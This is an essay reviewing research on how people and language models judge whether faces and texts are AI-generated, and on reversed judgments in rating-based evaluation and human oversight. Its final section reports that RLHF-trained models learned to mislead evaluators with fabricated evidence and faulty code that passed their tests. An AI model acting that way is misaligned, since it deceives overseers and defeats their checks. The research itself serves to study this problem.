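*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four preregistered experiments with 661 participants and StyleGAN2 faces. One tested the same people before and after training, and the others compared trained people with people who did a control task. In every experiment, participants performed below chance without the training and above chance with it. In the two experiments with a surprise second test 20 days later, trained participants still performed above chance. Trained participants also identified more AI faces and mistook fewer photographs for AI, so they had not merely become more suspicious.

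This is good evidence that the mistaken impression is not hard to correct. It doesn't show that information alone corrects it, because trainees received instructions and feedback together. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) partly separated the two by directing people's attention to qualities that differ between AI and real faces without telling them how to use those qualities. The Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) lists the six qualities as distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness.

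All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. Their confidence became a useful guide to their accuracy only after training. People who took the test twice without training did not show the same gains, so practice does not explain the improvement. A team at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated the experiment online. Accuracy rose by nearly 30% in under an hour, MacLaurin reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*. Earlier the same year, Gilbert had taken the super-recognisers' modest scores as a sign that people could not easily learn this skill.

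Both programmes suggest that viewers can already see the relevant qualities and mainly need to learn what they indicate. The results don't show whether AI faces stop looking human to trained viewers. A trained viewer might still find a face convincingly human but answer "AI" because she has learned to distrust faces like it.

A judge who starts below chance can also improve considerably without using any new information. Suppose her d′ is −0.49, the average for untrained Prolific participants who judged single faces in Gray and colleagues' study. If she stops relying on the cues that mislead her, her d′ may rise to about zero. If she reverses every answer, it will rise to +0.49, and she will be right about 60% of the time if she favors neither answer. A score of 55% or 60% after training may therefore show only that she has stopped reading cues backwards. To score much higher, she has to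 use information that didn't affect her answers before, or apply her existing cues more consistently.

By this standard, Gray and colleagues' short training removed the reversal in ordinary viewers but gave them no measurable skill, since their d′ ended near zero. Dawel and colleagues' best participants were almost perfect, which goes well beyond correcting a reversal. The difference may be due to what people were taught, since Gray and colleagues trained them to look for visible faults and Dawel and colleagues trained them to attend to the whole face. But the training sessions also differed in length, and nobody has compared the two methods on the same faces.

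### Telling learning from suspicion

Training can also raise the hit rate just by making people more suspicious, so that they reject more real photographs too. Researchers need both d′ and the criterion to distinguish suspicion from learning, because learning raises d′ while suspicion only lowers the criterion.

Kamali and colleagues reported both measures for their 32 intelligence analysts. The analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute presentation and then judged 40 more. The presentation showed 50 AI images and seven real ones, and covered errors in anatomy, surface style, objects, physics and social or historical setting. After the presentation, the analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 (p = .003). Their criterion fell by 0.12, a small, non-significant shift towards answering "AI".

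The study's headline result, a nine-point rise in accuracy, is less reliable. The researchers divided the images into two sets. Half the analysts saw set A before training and set B after it, and the others saw them in the opposite order. The published regression gives these averages:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72% | 68% |
| After training | 78% | 73% |

Accuracy on the same images therefore rose by five or six points. Kamali and colleagues calculate a gain of nine points by comparing how much each group improved. The group that started with set B went from 68% to 78%, a rise of ten points, and the group that started with set A went from 72% to 73%, a rise of one. But both groups received the training, so subtracting one rise from the other cancels its effect and leaves only the difference in difficulty between the two sets, counted twice.

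The same problem affects their conclusion that the improvement came mostly from real images. In a like-for-like comparison, accuracy rose by about eight points for AI images and three for real ones. The signal detection results avoid the problem because they average over the two orders. The corrected figures match them, with d′ rising from about 1.1 to 1.5.

These figures also show that the analysts got better at telling AI images from real ones, rather than just more suspicious. The share of AI images they identified rose from about 78% to 86%. If they had only lowered their threshold for calling an image AI, the share of real images they called AI would have risen from 36% to 48%, but it fell to 33%. However, no analysts took both tests without training, so practice may have contributed to the gain.

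Other programmes have had more mixed effects. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, which had 184 participants, trained people improved by 3.7 percentage points and ended 2.8 points ahead of an untrained group. They got better at recognising AI faces but worse at recognising real ones. A gain of that size may involve little learning, because a judge with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and a bias (c) of 0.5 towards answering "real" would gain two points just by losing that bias.

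Kamali and colleagues also describe training by Chen and others (a different team from the one that reanalysed the poetry ratings) that raised accuracy on GAN faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by five. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) cites as a likely reason that the trainees saw no real images while practising. The paper's own brief tips about visible anomalies improved detection without making people more sceptical of real images.

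Examples can help even without long instruction. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), seeing a few examples raised people's accuracy from 42% to 56% on AI images and from 78% to 82% on real ones. Their ability to tell the two apart (d′) rose from about 0.56 to 1.06, while their bias towards answering "real" (c) fell only from 0.48 to 0.38. They could already distinguish the images to some extent before seeing the examples, and their original hit rate of 42% was low because of that bias.

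### Readers who learn from their mistakes

Feedback made almost no difference to Jakesch and colleagues' profile readers, but it helped the readers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025). The 254 Czech speakers in that study judged 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o. Half the readers, chosen at random, saw the right answer after each pair but got no guidance on what to look for.

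Readers without feedback were right 55.4% of the time, and those with feedback 65.1%. These rates correspond to d′ values of 0.19 and 0.55 under the formula for paired tests. The gap opened during the experiment, as the odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each new pair only in the feedback group. A few readers without feedback were wrong on most pairs, apparently because they stuck to a bad strategy. No reader with feedback did this.

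In the experiment, one reversed cue, readability, also misled readers less when they received feedback. Readers found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet they tended to think that the more readable passage was human. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were 7.9 times as high when they found the human passage more readable as when they found the AI passage more readable. With feedback, the odds were 3.4 times as high. These ratios and the overall scores imply that when the AI passage seemed more readable, readers were right roughly 42% of the time without feedback and 58% with it.

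Readers with feedback therefore stopped doing worse than chance on those pairs, but they did not start treating readability as a sign of AI, which would have pushed the ratio below 1. They kept some of their tendency to take readable text as human-written, so the perceptual explanation remains possible, although 17 pairs is not much practice.

Readers without feedback did worse than chance on the answers they were most certain of, while readers with feedback were usually right when they were certain. This suggests that the readers without feedback were relying on firm but mistaken ideas about AI writing.

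The texts may explain the difference from Jakesch and colleagues' result. Their models had trained on thousands of real profiles, and the measured differences between AI and human profiles were small. Feedback can only teach people to use differences they can notice within a dozen or so examples. Seeing both texts at once, as the Czech readers did, also helps.

### People who write with AI

Experience may teach similar lessons more slowly. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read non-fiction articles from American publications such as *National Geographic*, along with AI articles generated from the same titles and subtitles. Five of the readers often used language models for writing or editing, while the other four used them only for other things or not at all.

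In the first batch of 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, the four less experienced readers labelled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human articles as AI-generated (d′ = 0.13, no better than guessing). The readers who often used AI for writing labelled 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human articles as AI-generated (d′ = 3.2). The five frequent users received no training or feedback, yet their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles over five batches.

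The readers' explanations fit the outdated-beliefs account well. The less experienced readers took any unusual word as a sign of AI, while those who often used AI to write looked for particular words that language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The less experienced readers also thought correct grammar was a sign of a human author, although the human articles contained more mistakes. Jakesch and colleagues' readers had made the same error when judging text from older models.

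But the experiment can't show that experience caused the skill. Russell and colleagues first tested five people, found that one was nearly perfect, and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. People who edit for a living may read more closely than others and be more likely to use language models. The result shows that people can do the task very well, but so few readers give little evidence of how common the ability is.

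Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how well they detected it. However, they asked about use of any kind. Some of the less successful readers in Russell and colleagues' study also used AI for tasks other than writing. People may learn more about what AI prose is like from correcting AI drafts than from asking a chatbot for facts.

The newest model in Russell and colleagues' experiment was OpenAI's o1-Pro. In Laubrock's work, people recognised German chat messages from more recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, at rates well above chance. Some of those messages had been revised using students' comments about what still sounded like AI. The result shows that readers' accuracy doesn't necessarily fall to chance or below as models improve, but it doesn't show whether frequent AI users have an advantage.

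### Lessons that stop working

Even good judges can rely on a cue that stops working when the generator changes. Russell and colleagues tested people who often use AI for writing, and the table gives the share of AI articles that each of them detected. "Humanised" articles came from a prompt designed to make the text harder to detect.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, humanised |
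|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

Reader 3 relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, and that rule failed almost completely on o1-Pro's articles. Reader 2 depended on a list of typical AI words and had never used Claude, whose typical words are different. Reader 2 also mistook 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch for AI. The majority verdict stayed accurate because the five readers did not all depend on the same cues.

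Lessons about visible faults in pictures become outdated even more easily, because a software update or a different prompt can remove the faults, according to Scientific American. Dawel and colleagues hope that global qualities such as proportion will last longer as clues, because these qualities reflect how generators learn from many faces. But the Australian National University says the team still has to find out whether the training works for faces from generators other than StyleGAN.

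Training may not always help, because a cue that works for one image generator may mislead people about another. DISCERN-AI teaches that distinctive faces are more likely to be real, which was true of the StyleGAN2 faces. But when Ivory and colleagues used Adobe Firefly, people rated the AI faces as slightly more distinctive than the photographs. A viewer who applied the lesson to those pictures might do worse than someone with no training.

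Laubrock found that adding 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing to a language model's training data improved its judgments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but made its judgments of chat messages worse than chance. No one has shown the same effect in people, though to test for it, researchers would only need to add a second generator or a second kind of text after the training.

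## What reversed judgments do to evaluations built on human ratings

Researchers often evaluate an AI system by asking people to rate its output. They may count how often raters call the output human or prefer it to human work. These raters seldom receive training that helps people read cues correctly. If they read the cues backwards, a system can earn a high score by producing more of the features that mislead them.

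Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about this practice in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. They recruited 780 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and gave each five short passages (stories, local news articles or recipes), some written by people and some by GPT-2 or GPT-3. Raters were right 57.9% of the time in the GPT-2 groups but only 49.9% in the GPT-3 groups.

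Raters in the GPT-3 groups answered "human" about two-thirds of the time. If half the passages were AI-generated, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate were both about 35%, which gives a d′ of zero and a c of about 0.37. These raters leaned towards "human" but did not show a reversal.

The raters' explanations were more worrying than their scores. In a sample of 150 explanations, about 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or style, and 25% concerned content. Raters cited spelling mistakes, formality and clarity as evidence of human authorship and of machine authorship. GPT-3 already wrote fluently, and its mistakes were more often in content than in form. Someone who judges a text by its fluency will miss those mistakes, whether asked who wrote it or how good it is.

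### More judges can make the answer worse

A common remedy for unreliable raters is to recruit more of them and take the majority answer. This helps if each rater is right more often than wrong. In the first experiment by Miller and colleagues, average accuracy was 42.6%. Suppose 101 people judge an item, each has a 42.6% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has a probability of

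Σ C(101, k) · .426ᵏ · .574¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ .07,

where the sum runs from k = 51 to k = 101 and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 101. On average, 43 of the 101 will be right, with a standard deviation of only five, so they seldom reach 51.

| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is 42.6% accurate | Majority right if each judge is 57.4% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 57% |
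| 3 | 39% | 61% |
| 11 | 31% | 69% |
| 101 | 7% | 93% |

A real crowd would rarely be only 7% accurate over a whole set of faces, because faces differ and people who rely on the same cue misjudge the same ones. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, 93% of participants called one AI face human, but 82% correctly called another AI face AI. A majority vote among many such people would be certain to get the first face wrong and the second right. With enough voters, the crowd's accuracy is the share of items that most people get right.

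Suppose the items vary as much as those in the earlier stimulus-sampling example, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If individuals still average 42.6%, a very large crowd will be right on about 34% of the items. With a standard deviation of 1, it will be right on about 40%. At the extreme, where everyone agrees on every item, the crowd is exactly as accurate as one person.

A crowd deciding by majority vote can even beat 50% when its members average less than that. If 55% of people are right on each of 60 items and 24% are right on each of another 40, individual accuracy is again 42.6%. But a large crowd will be right on all of the first 60 items and none of the others, for a score of 60%. So we can't tell from average accuracy alone whether voting will help.

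This may be why experiments on pooling have had mixed results. Kramer and Cartledge (2024), in *Crowds Improve Human Detection of AI-Synthesised Faces*, found that larger crowds did better. Averaging two answers from the same person barely helped, perhaps because people mostly repeat their own mistakes. In a second experiment, participants also estimated how many others would agree with them. A majority vote worked best for small crowds. For larger ones, the best method was to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the crowd predicts. If 40% of people call a face AI but the crowd expects only 25% to do so, this method picks "AI". It can pick the right answer even when only a minority gives it, if that minority knows that most people will be fooled.

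Dunn and colleagues found no such benefit for ordinary viewers. Dolan reports that combining the answers of eight super-recognisers clearly raised their accuracy, but combining the controls' answers did not. The controls were right 50.7% of the time, so pooling could add little. Even if their errors had been independent, a vote among nine of them would have been right only about 52% of the time.

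Discussion may work differently from voting because one person who notices a flaw can point it out to the others. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now*, studied collaborative detection on the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI. The title suggests that communities may be able to detect current AI media even though individuals cannot.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

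Researchers often check ratings by measuring how well the raters agree. Low agreement suggests the ratings are unreliable, but high agreement shows only that the raters are responding to the same cue. If that cue indicates the opposite of what they believe, they will agree on the wrong answers.

Suppose every rater's impression of humanness correlates at .80 with how smoothly a text reads, and that raters have nothing else in common. Any two raters will then correlate at .80 × .80 = .64. Suppose also that smoothness correlates at −.50 with human authorship, because the AI texts are smoother. Each rater's impressions will then correlate with human authorship at .80 × −.50 = −.40. Averaging ten raters gives a score with a reliability of about .95, which most researchers would consider excellent. But that score correlates with human authorship at −.49, worse than a single rater's −.40, because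 averaging reduces random noise and leaves the error the raters share.

Clark and colleagues tried three brief kinds of training and found that higher agreement between raters did not go with higher accuracy. Agreement was highest for stories judged after written instructions, where accuracy was 50%, and lower for recipes judged after worked examples, where accuracy was 56%. But all the agreement figures were close to zero, so this is weak evidence about what happens when raters agree strongly.

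Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they share, either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment in which people labelled images of blood cells to identify immature cells called blasts. With one way of collecting labels, the crowd missed about 55% of the blasts no matter how many people judged each image. After the researchers corrected the crowd's tendency to underestimate, extra judgments did reduce misses.

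### Reversing the answers

If a researcher reversed every answer after collecting the ratings, an accuracy of 42.6% would become 57.4%, and the majority verdict of 101 independent judges would be right 93% of the time instead of 7%.

But reversing the answers would ruin ratings that were mostly right to begin with. When Ivory and colleagues tested faces made with Adobe Firefly, participants were right about 66% of the time. Reversing their answers would have reduced that to 34%. Reversal also wouldn't help with the non-White StyleGAN2 faces, on which people performed at chance. Researchers therefore need items of known origin from the same source as the unlabelled ones. If the set mixes several generators or kinds of text, they need such items from each.

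Hegeman and Trueblood (2024), in *Recalibrated Wisdom of Crowds in Detection of AI-Generated Images*, tried a more flexible version. They reanalysed Miller and colleagues' data and ran their own experiment, in which people gave the probability that each face was fake. They set aside 32 labelled faces, half of them real, and used each judge's answers on these to fit a logistic regression:

P(AI) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b·x)).

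x is the judge's original rating and P(AI) is the corrected one. If her ratings tend to be backwards, b is negative and reverses them. If her ratings are unrelated to the truth, b is near zero and her corrected ratings are all near the middle, where they have little influence. The constant a corrects for a general leaning towards one answer.

Averaging the judgments worked only after they were corrected. Giving more weight to accurate judges helped somewhat, but a positive weight can only reduce the influence of a judge who is usually wrong and can't use the information in her mistakes.

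Thirty-two faces give only a rough estimate of one person's accuracy. Someone with a true accuracy of 42.6% has about a 15% chance of getting more than half of them right, and the correction would then probably fail to fix their reversed answers. Averaging over many judges makes such errors less serious. But the labelled and test faces all came from Nightingale and Farid's set, so the result doesn't show that the corrections would work with another generator.

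### Tuning a system on reversed cues

Developers can also use ratings to train a system to produce output that scores higher. A hypothetical example shows what happens if raters read one cue correctly and another backwards.

Suppose AI texts read more smoothly than human ones and contain less specific detail. We can measure both features in standard deviations from the average human text, so human texts average zero on each. The AI texts start at +1 for smoothness and −1 for detail. Raters correctly take detail as a sign of a human author, but they make the same mistake about smoothness. Their humanness score is

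0.5 × smoothness + 0.3 × detail.

Each round of tuning changes the features in proportion to their effect on the score, adding 0.5 to smoothness and 0.3 to detail.

| AI texts | Smoothness | Detail | Humanness score | Raters' d′ | Best possible d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.20 | −0.34 | 1.41 |
| After one round | 1.5 | −0.7 | 0.54 | −0.93 | 1.66 |
| After two rounds | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0.88 | −1.51 | 2.04 |

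The AI texts' level of detail approaches the human average, but their smoothness moves away from it faster. The last column gives the sensitivity of a judge who knows exactly how the two kinds of text differ. If the features are unrelated and vary equally, this sensitivity is the distance between the average AI text and the average human text, √(smoothness² + detail²). After two rounds, the raters are much more convinced that the AI texts are human, but an informed judge would detect those texts more easily than before.

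The example also points to a general rule. If x is the average AI text, h the average human text and w the raters' weights, a small step of size ε in the direction of w changes the squared distance between the texts by about

2ε · w·(x − h).

The quantity w·(x − h) is the AI texts' humanness score minus the human texts' score, so tuning brings AI texts closer to human ones until the scores are equal, then moves them further away. Real raters don't add up cues this neatly, and real tuning may change several features together, so the turning point won't be exact. Still, developers who want output that resembles human work should pause tuning and examine the output once it starts to outscore human work. The profiles that Jakesch and colleagues optimised had passed that point, since raters called them human more often than they did human-written ones.

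### Origin, quality and preference

A single rating may mix judgments about who made something, how good it is, and whether people prefer it to the alternatives. Reversed judgments are errors about who made it, but researchers often use them to draw conclusions about quality and preference.

Akpinar and colleagues asked about all three for research abstracts. Each abstract had one version written by its original authors, one written by a language model, and one written by the authors and edited by the model. Readers who had to guess the origin did no better than chance, and identified only three of 33 fully AI-generated abstracts. They also had no significant preference for any version. Readers who knew the origins chose the edited version 55% of the time, although they did not rate it significantly clearer than the other two. A developer could therefore describe the same model as indistinguishable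 from people, no better than people, or most useful when it edits their work, depending on the question.

Asking people to guess whether AI wrote a text also seems to change how they read it. Readers who had to guess looked for signs of authorship, such as odd phrasing, while those who knew the origins commented more on missing numbers and evidence. People may therefore rate quality differently just after being asked to spot AI than when asked about quality alone.

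Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, show that average quality ratings can also misrepresent preferences. Suppose a reader values texts on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 but must round each value up to a whole number when she rates a text. She values all of system X's texts at 2.0, so she rates them 2. She values half of system Y's texts at 1.1 and half at 2.1, so she rates them 2 and 3. Y's average rating is 2.5, against 2 for X, even though she values Y's texts less on average (1.6 against 2.0). Rounding up can reverse the order of two systems only if their average values are less than one point apart, but new systems are often that close to the ones they replace.

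One group of researchers recommends letting people read output from two systems and then estimate how often they would prefer one to the other. With stories by four sizes of GPT-3 and by people, this method recovered all five preferences the researchers had expected, while average ratings recovered two. The ratings also put human stories significantly below those by the largest model, a result the researchers considered probably wrong.

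That last conclusion conflates two of the questions. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky based their expectation about the largest model on Clark and colleagues' finding that people could not tell its writing from human writing. But people who can't identify the author may still prefer one text. Porter and Machery's readers identified the origin of poems at close to chance, yet strongly preferred the AI ones. The low ratings for human stories might have come from a flaw in the method, or readers might really have liked those stories less.

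### What an author's name does to a rating

False labels changed which music people preferred, and labels affect literary judgments too. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. 556 people read pairs of passages and chose which passage in each pair better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or a dream.

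| Labels on the passages | GPT-4's passage chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

The passages were the same in all three groups, so the gap of 13.7 points between correct and swapped labels comes from the labels alone. Averaged across those two groups, which cancels out the labels' effect, people chose GPT-4's passage about 55% of the time, as they did with no labels. The writing gave GPT-4 an advantage of about five points over an even split, but each set of labels moved the result by about seven, enough to change which author appeared to be better.

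Part of this effect may be due to Queneau's reputation, because the human label named him and the AI label named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin tested neutral labels only on AI judges, so a plain "human" label could affect people less. The labels also seemed to matter less where readers could check the answer. One exercise banned the letter "e", and GPT-4 used it nine times. Only 6 of 33 people chose GPT-4's version when it was labeled as Queneau's, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labeled correctly.

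In an evaluation without labels, raters may guess which passage is AI-generated, and guesses that are wrong more often than right would slightly favour the AI system. If raters credit the AI passage to a human in 58% of pairs, rather than the 50% expected from random guessing, and a guess has the same 13.7-point effect as a label, the AI passage gains about one percentage point (0.08 × 13.7). As with the poems, that is too little to explain a strong preference for AI work.

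### Drop the question or correct the answers?

Clark and colleagues recommend evaluating text by whether it is useful instead of whether it seems human, for example by asking whether advice helps or by having people write stories with the system. This avoids rewarding a system for matching people's ideas about human writing, and it suits tasks in which the best answer need not resemble a human one. But usefulness tests cost more, and raters can misjudge usefulness too, especially if they judge advice by how well it reads.

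The alternative is to keep asking raters about origin and use labelled items to correct their answers, as Hegeman and Trueblood did. This is better for finding out where a set of unlabelled pictures came from, but the corrected answers still don't measure quality. If a perfectly calibrated crowd established that ChatGPT wrote a poem, we still wouldn't know whether the poem was good.

Researchers who study deception also have a reason to keep the uncorrected answers. Someone looking at a fake profile has no labelled examples and nobody to reverse her judgment. The raw share of people who call a picture human is the right measure of how often it will fool people, and correcting it would hide the danger. The case for dropping origin judgments is therefore strong in studies of quality but weak in studies of deception. Clark and colleagues advise training raters with examples first if researchers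 must use small online tests.

### What to report

Readers can tell a reversal from a leaning, and judge how far either result extends, if a report gives them the following:

- The hit rate and the false-alarm rate, with a clear statement of which kind of item counts as the signal. An accuracy figure should come with the share of items that were AI-generated.
- d′ and c with their confidence intervals, and the formula for d′ if items appeared in pairs.
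- How the researchers obtained both the AI and the human items, including the generator, the prompts, the number of candidates, the rule for rejecting any, and later editing.
- The number of items as well as the number of judges, an analysis that allows for differences between items, and the results for each item.
- A check on items of known origin from the same source. If the researchers corrected or reversed any answers, they should choose the correction on one set of labelled items and test it on another.
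- The exact questions, in order, with any instructions, training or labels that raters saw. Origin, quality and preference each need their own question, and preferably their own raters.

Gray and colleagues come close to this standard in their study of StyleGAN3 faces. They define a hit, report d′ and c for every group, describe how they chose the faces, and repeat the test with pairs. The false-alarm rates are in a supplement. They also plot the effect of training on each AI face. On nine of the 80 faces, trained participants from Prolific did worse than untrained ones, which can't be seen in the averages.

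## What reversed judgments imply for human oversight of AI

People check a great deal of AI output. Raters approve or reject answers that developers then use for training, programmers review AI-written code, and researchers decide which AI-written proposals to pursue. If these reviewers read cues backwards, as viewers of StyleGAN faces did, they would be more likely to approve bad work than good work.

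### Does the finding carry over?

In a review task, the signal is a flawed output rather than an AI-generated item. The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs a reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs she rejects. A negative d′ means flawed outputs look better to her than sound ones.

Suppose Cara, the invented judge with a hit rate of .35 and a false-alarm rate of .50, reviews 100 AI answers, 30 of them wrong. She accepts about 20 of the wrong answers and 35 of the right ones, so 36% of the answers she accepts are wrong, compared with 30% if she approved answers at random. If a second reviewer with the same rates must also approve each answer, and their errors are independent, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to 42%. Adding a third such reviewer raises it to almost half.

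People who worry about human oversight of AI point out that hurried reviewers rely on the same cues that misled judges in detection studies. They trust an answer that reads smoothly, sounds confident or looks familiar. If those features are more common in wrong answers, adding reviewers adds error, just as adding voters does when most voters are wrong.

One objection to applying these findings to oversight is that spotting who made something and spotting a mistake are different tasks. An overseer usually sees only AI output, so the features that distinguish AI writing from human writing don't help her tell right answers from wrong ones. If right and wrong answers are equally fluent, trusting fluency will make her approve more of both, but this bias can't make her sensitivity (d′) negative. She can also check an answer by running a program or looking up a fact, whereas a reader has no such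 test for who wrote a poem.

Judgments reverse only when wrong answers look better than right ones, and selection can cause this. Suppose a filter passes every answer that is either correct or well presented. All the wrong answers that pass are well presented, but some of the right ones are not. A reviewer who goes by presentation will then approve a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, even if presentation was unrelated to correctness before the filter. Training a model on human approval could have a similar effect, because it rewards both good answers and persuasive ones.

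### Wrong answers that win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second model that predicts the ratings. The team had people check a model's outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which version had produced each one.

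In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. The team sampled 250 questions for each task.

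For question answering, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests for each program, which imitated the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Estimated d′, before → after |
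|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 0.36 → −0.44 |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 0.47 → 0.11 |
| Programs, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 0.98 → 0.22 |

The last column is an estimate, because Wen and colleagues did not calculate d′. If a share a of the outputs is correct and evaluators make errors at a rate e, then

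F = [e − (1 − a)(1 − H)]/a,

where 1 − H is the share of wrong outputs that they accept. The table assumes that half the outputs were correct. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, which makes the estimates rougher still.

The first row nevertheless looks like a real reversal. If half the answers were correct, any error rate above 50% means that evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, regardless of how their errors were split between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. The estimate stays negative unless fewer than about 22% of the answers were correct, and a model picking one of two options at random would get about half right. An error rate of 58.5% on 250 answers is about 2.7 standard errors above 50%, or somewhat fewer after allowing for differences between evaluators.

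The sign of d′ in the second row is uncertain, because it would be slightly negative if more than about 54% of the answers were correct. For programs, the estimate is positive whatever share was correct. Those evaluators became much worse at finding faults, but they still rejected faulty programs more often than correct ones.

Evaluators could run the programs, which may explain the difference. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, and few people can read that much in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, an evaluator cited made-up statistics as a reason to agree. Running a program provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's argument, but training weakened that check too. The trained model's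 faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, and they were harder to read.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' errors. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A model rewarded for correctness instead of approval misled people far less often, which points to the approval signal as the cause.

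The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, so the effect may differ in size in current systems. It also tested only two tasks, under tight time limits. But it shows that the objection can fail when reviewers have no time to check an answer and the model has learned from verdicts like theirs.

### Information that does not reach the answer

The language models that Laubrock tested also treated cues as evidence for the wrong answer, so replacing a hurried human judge with an AI may not prevent reversed judgments, even though the AI could process the whole passage in seconds. But researchers can examine a model's internals to see where the judgment goes wrong.

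As a language model reads a text, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, at each word and each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers choose the weights using texts of known origin, then test the probe on texts it hasn't seen. If the probe separates AI from human texts, the activations contain information about authorship. The model's own answers may still not reflect that information, or may reverse it, so that the model tends to label AI texts as human and human texts as AI.

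Laubrock compared probes with answers in six families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Laubrock measured the answers by how likely the model was to produce the German word for "AI" rather than the one for "human" as its next word. The table gives d′ for the finished models on three sets of German texts. The last column shows how well the same models told true from false statements containing a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

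| | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 | 4.54 |
| Answers: Gemma 3 4B | −0.72 | −0.34 | −0.49 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.81 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.80 | −1.01 | −0.02 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.28 | −0.45 | −0.44 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.70 | −0.07 | −0.04 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 3.80 |

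The probes separated AI from human texts well in every set, but many of the answers ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made this worse on average. Laubrock compared each post-trained model with its base version on the same prompt, and d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). The size of the fall depended on the prompt's wording, and OLMo 2 improved on the chat messages.

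These negative values describe the order of the models' preferences. The models' one-word answers hardly varied, and in 23 of 36 conditions a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Anyone who saw only those answers would have noticed that the models strongly favored one answer, but would have missed the reversal in the order of their preferences.

To find where the change took place, Laubrock swapped activations between the base version of Apertus and a version after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. On the textbook summaries, the base version had a d′ of 0.43. Replacing its activations for the summary with the fine-tuned version's, halfway through the network, left d′ unchanged. Replacing its activations for the question that followed lowered d′ to −0.42, below the fine-tuned version's own −0.04. By that depth, the difference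 lay in how the model turned its information into an answer. In earlier layers, the activations for the summary also contributed.

The last column of the table supports the objection that skill at one judgment predicts little about skill at another. Qwen3 had the most negative d′ for newspaper segments but scored 4.54 on negated statements, the highest value the test can give. Judgments of truth can also be reversed. The base version of Apertus had a d′ of −0.88 on the negated statements, although a probe could perfectly separate the true ones from the false ones, and fine-tuning raised its d′ to 4.54.

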